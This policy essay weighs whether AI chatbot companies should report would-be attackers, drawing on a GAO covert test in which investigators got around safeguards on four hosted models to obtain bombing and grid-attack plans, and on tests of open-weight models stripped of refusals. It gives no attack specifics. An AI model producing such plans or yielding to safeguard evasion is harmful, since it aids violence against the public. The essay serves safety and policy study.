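In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as attackers on the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). They asked two platforms for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced usable plans in less than 12 hours, and GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

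The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform and got around them each time. GAO's summary of the platforms' responses lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, but no reports to the police.

This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that hosted models will expose attackers. Each company's software detected a problem, so the second premise held, but nothing in the summary indicates that a warning went any further. The reasons could be innocent. A refusal may be automatic and never reach a human reviewer, or a reviewer may have decided that the user was a researcher. Four tests are also too few to estimate a rate. Auditors know exactly when they triggered a safeguard, so in future tests they could ask each company whether anyone read the flagged conversations and how long that took.

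Investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have blocked the view in another, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content, but that it could not verify the results. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans hearings.

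Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO also found the information was not new, but that the platforms could turn it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Speed could matter, since plots with very short planning fail less often than longer ones. A faster plan does not by itself shorten the buying and building that follow, but it leaves less time for friends or police to notice while the plotter is still working out what to do. Companies also have less time to respond, because a reviewer who reaches a flagged conversation the next day may find that the user already has the plan. Reporting the user would still be useful if they had not yet acquired the materials.

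### Models that nobody monitors

This monitoring works only if the conversation passes through a company's servers. When someone runs an open-weight model offline on their own computer, the developer receives no messages to flag and has no account to close.

Someone who uses an open-weight model at home avoids the informant and the referral, as well as the new trace that a hosted model would leave. Najibullah Zazi emailed an al-Qaeda courier about explosives. A future attacker who asked a model on his laptop instead might not be noticed until he bought the materials.

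Developers train many open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove that training from a published model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two open ones with their safeguards removed in this way, using almost 2,500 single questions based on real terrorist uses. Across all the models, about a third of the responses (32 per cent, according to DW) gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The two models without safeguards complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

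A weak model may comply with a request and still give bad advice, and two models are a small sample. But the result suggests that a developer can't rely on safeguards remaining in place once it has published a model.

Among models that still had their safeguards, being open or closed did not determine how safe a model was. Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, which is open, ranked safest. So an open model can refuse as reliably as a hosted one when it is released, but its developer can't keep the refusals in place or find out who has been asking for help. A later round of tests was no more encouraging, with three in five models failing, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

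Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best hosted ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months. Suppose a hosted model became the first that could coach a novice through some dangerous task. If the gap for that task was similar, the model's developer could monitor everyone getting this help from AI for only a few months. After that, an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model unobserved.

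The gap matters less for simpler weapons, because printed manuals explained bomb-making decades ago and an open-weight model from a year or two ago may already explain it well enough. The gap matters more for tasks that only the most capable models can help with, which may include some laboratory work.

However, many people use open-weight models through a website or app, whose operator can monitor their conversations much as OpenAI monitors ChatGPT. The largest models need expensive hardware, so an attacker might have to rent it from a cloud company, which would at least have a payment record. That record is weaker evidence than a chat log, and it won't exist if the attacker can use a small model on their own computer instead.

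### Would reporting drive attackers away?

If attackers learn that chatbot companies report users to the police, some will switch to models that nobody monitors. Let *h* be the share of capable attackers who use a monitored model, and *c* the share of those attackers whom police stop because of the monitoring. Monitoring stops *h* × *c* of all capable attackers. Stricter reporting raises *c* but may lower *h*.

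| Reporting policy | Capable attackers who use a monitored model (*h*) | Share of those stopped (*c*) | Share of all capable attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Report serious cases | 85% | 40% | 34% |
| Report anything doubtful | 40% | 60% | 24% |

In this example, reporting serious cases stops a third of attackers, just enough to meet the target from the earlier calculation. Reporting anything doubtful stops fewer, because more than half of the attackers who had used a monitored model have stopped using one. Both policies stop more attackers than never reporting, so the risk of driving people away is not in itself a reason never to report.

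But an attacker who leaves a hosted model also escapes its refusals. Someone who might have given up after ChatGPT refused could get an answer from a model with its safeguards removed. If enough people did this, strict reporting could raise the number of capable attackers while lowering the share that police catch.

Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers switch, though some clearly could. ICCT points to research showing that extremists share tips on getting past chatbots' safeguards, and they could also share news of which companies call the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that people who misuse its models may use several models at different stages of their work. That finding comes from cases such as covert influence campaigns, whose operators are probably better organised than most lone attackers. Still, it means that a single company may see only part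 of a plan, just as each shop in the Cologne case received only some of the orders.

Other evidence suggests that many attackers don't think that far ahead. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account with the company that banned her. The men in Sydney and Brazil allegedly described killings to hosted chatbots in 2026, after the Canadian case made referrals a public issue. Boko Haram's factions reportedly used hosted chatbots too, although they had little reason to fear arrest. People in distress or acting on impulse may keep using whatever app is already on their phone, while a patient attacker with technical skills has more reason to switch and can do so more easily.

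Strict reporting could also drive away people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm users in distress and direct them to crisis services or people they trust. Someone with frightening thoughts may not mention them to a chatbot if doing so could lead to a police visit, and would then miss this support.
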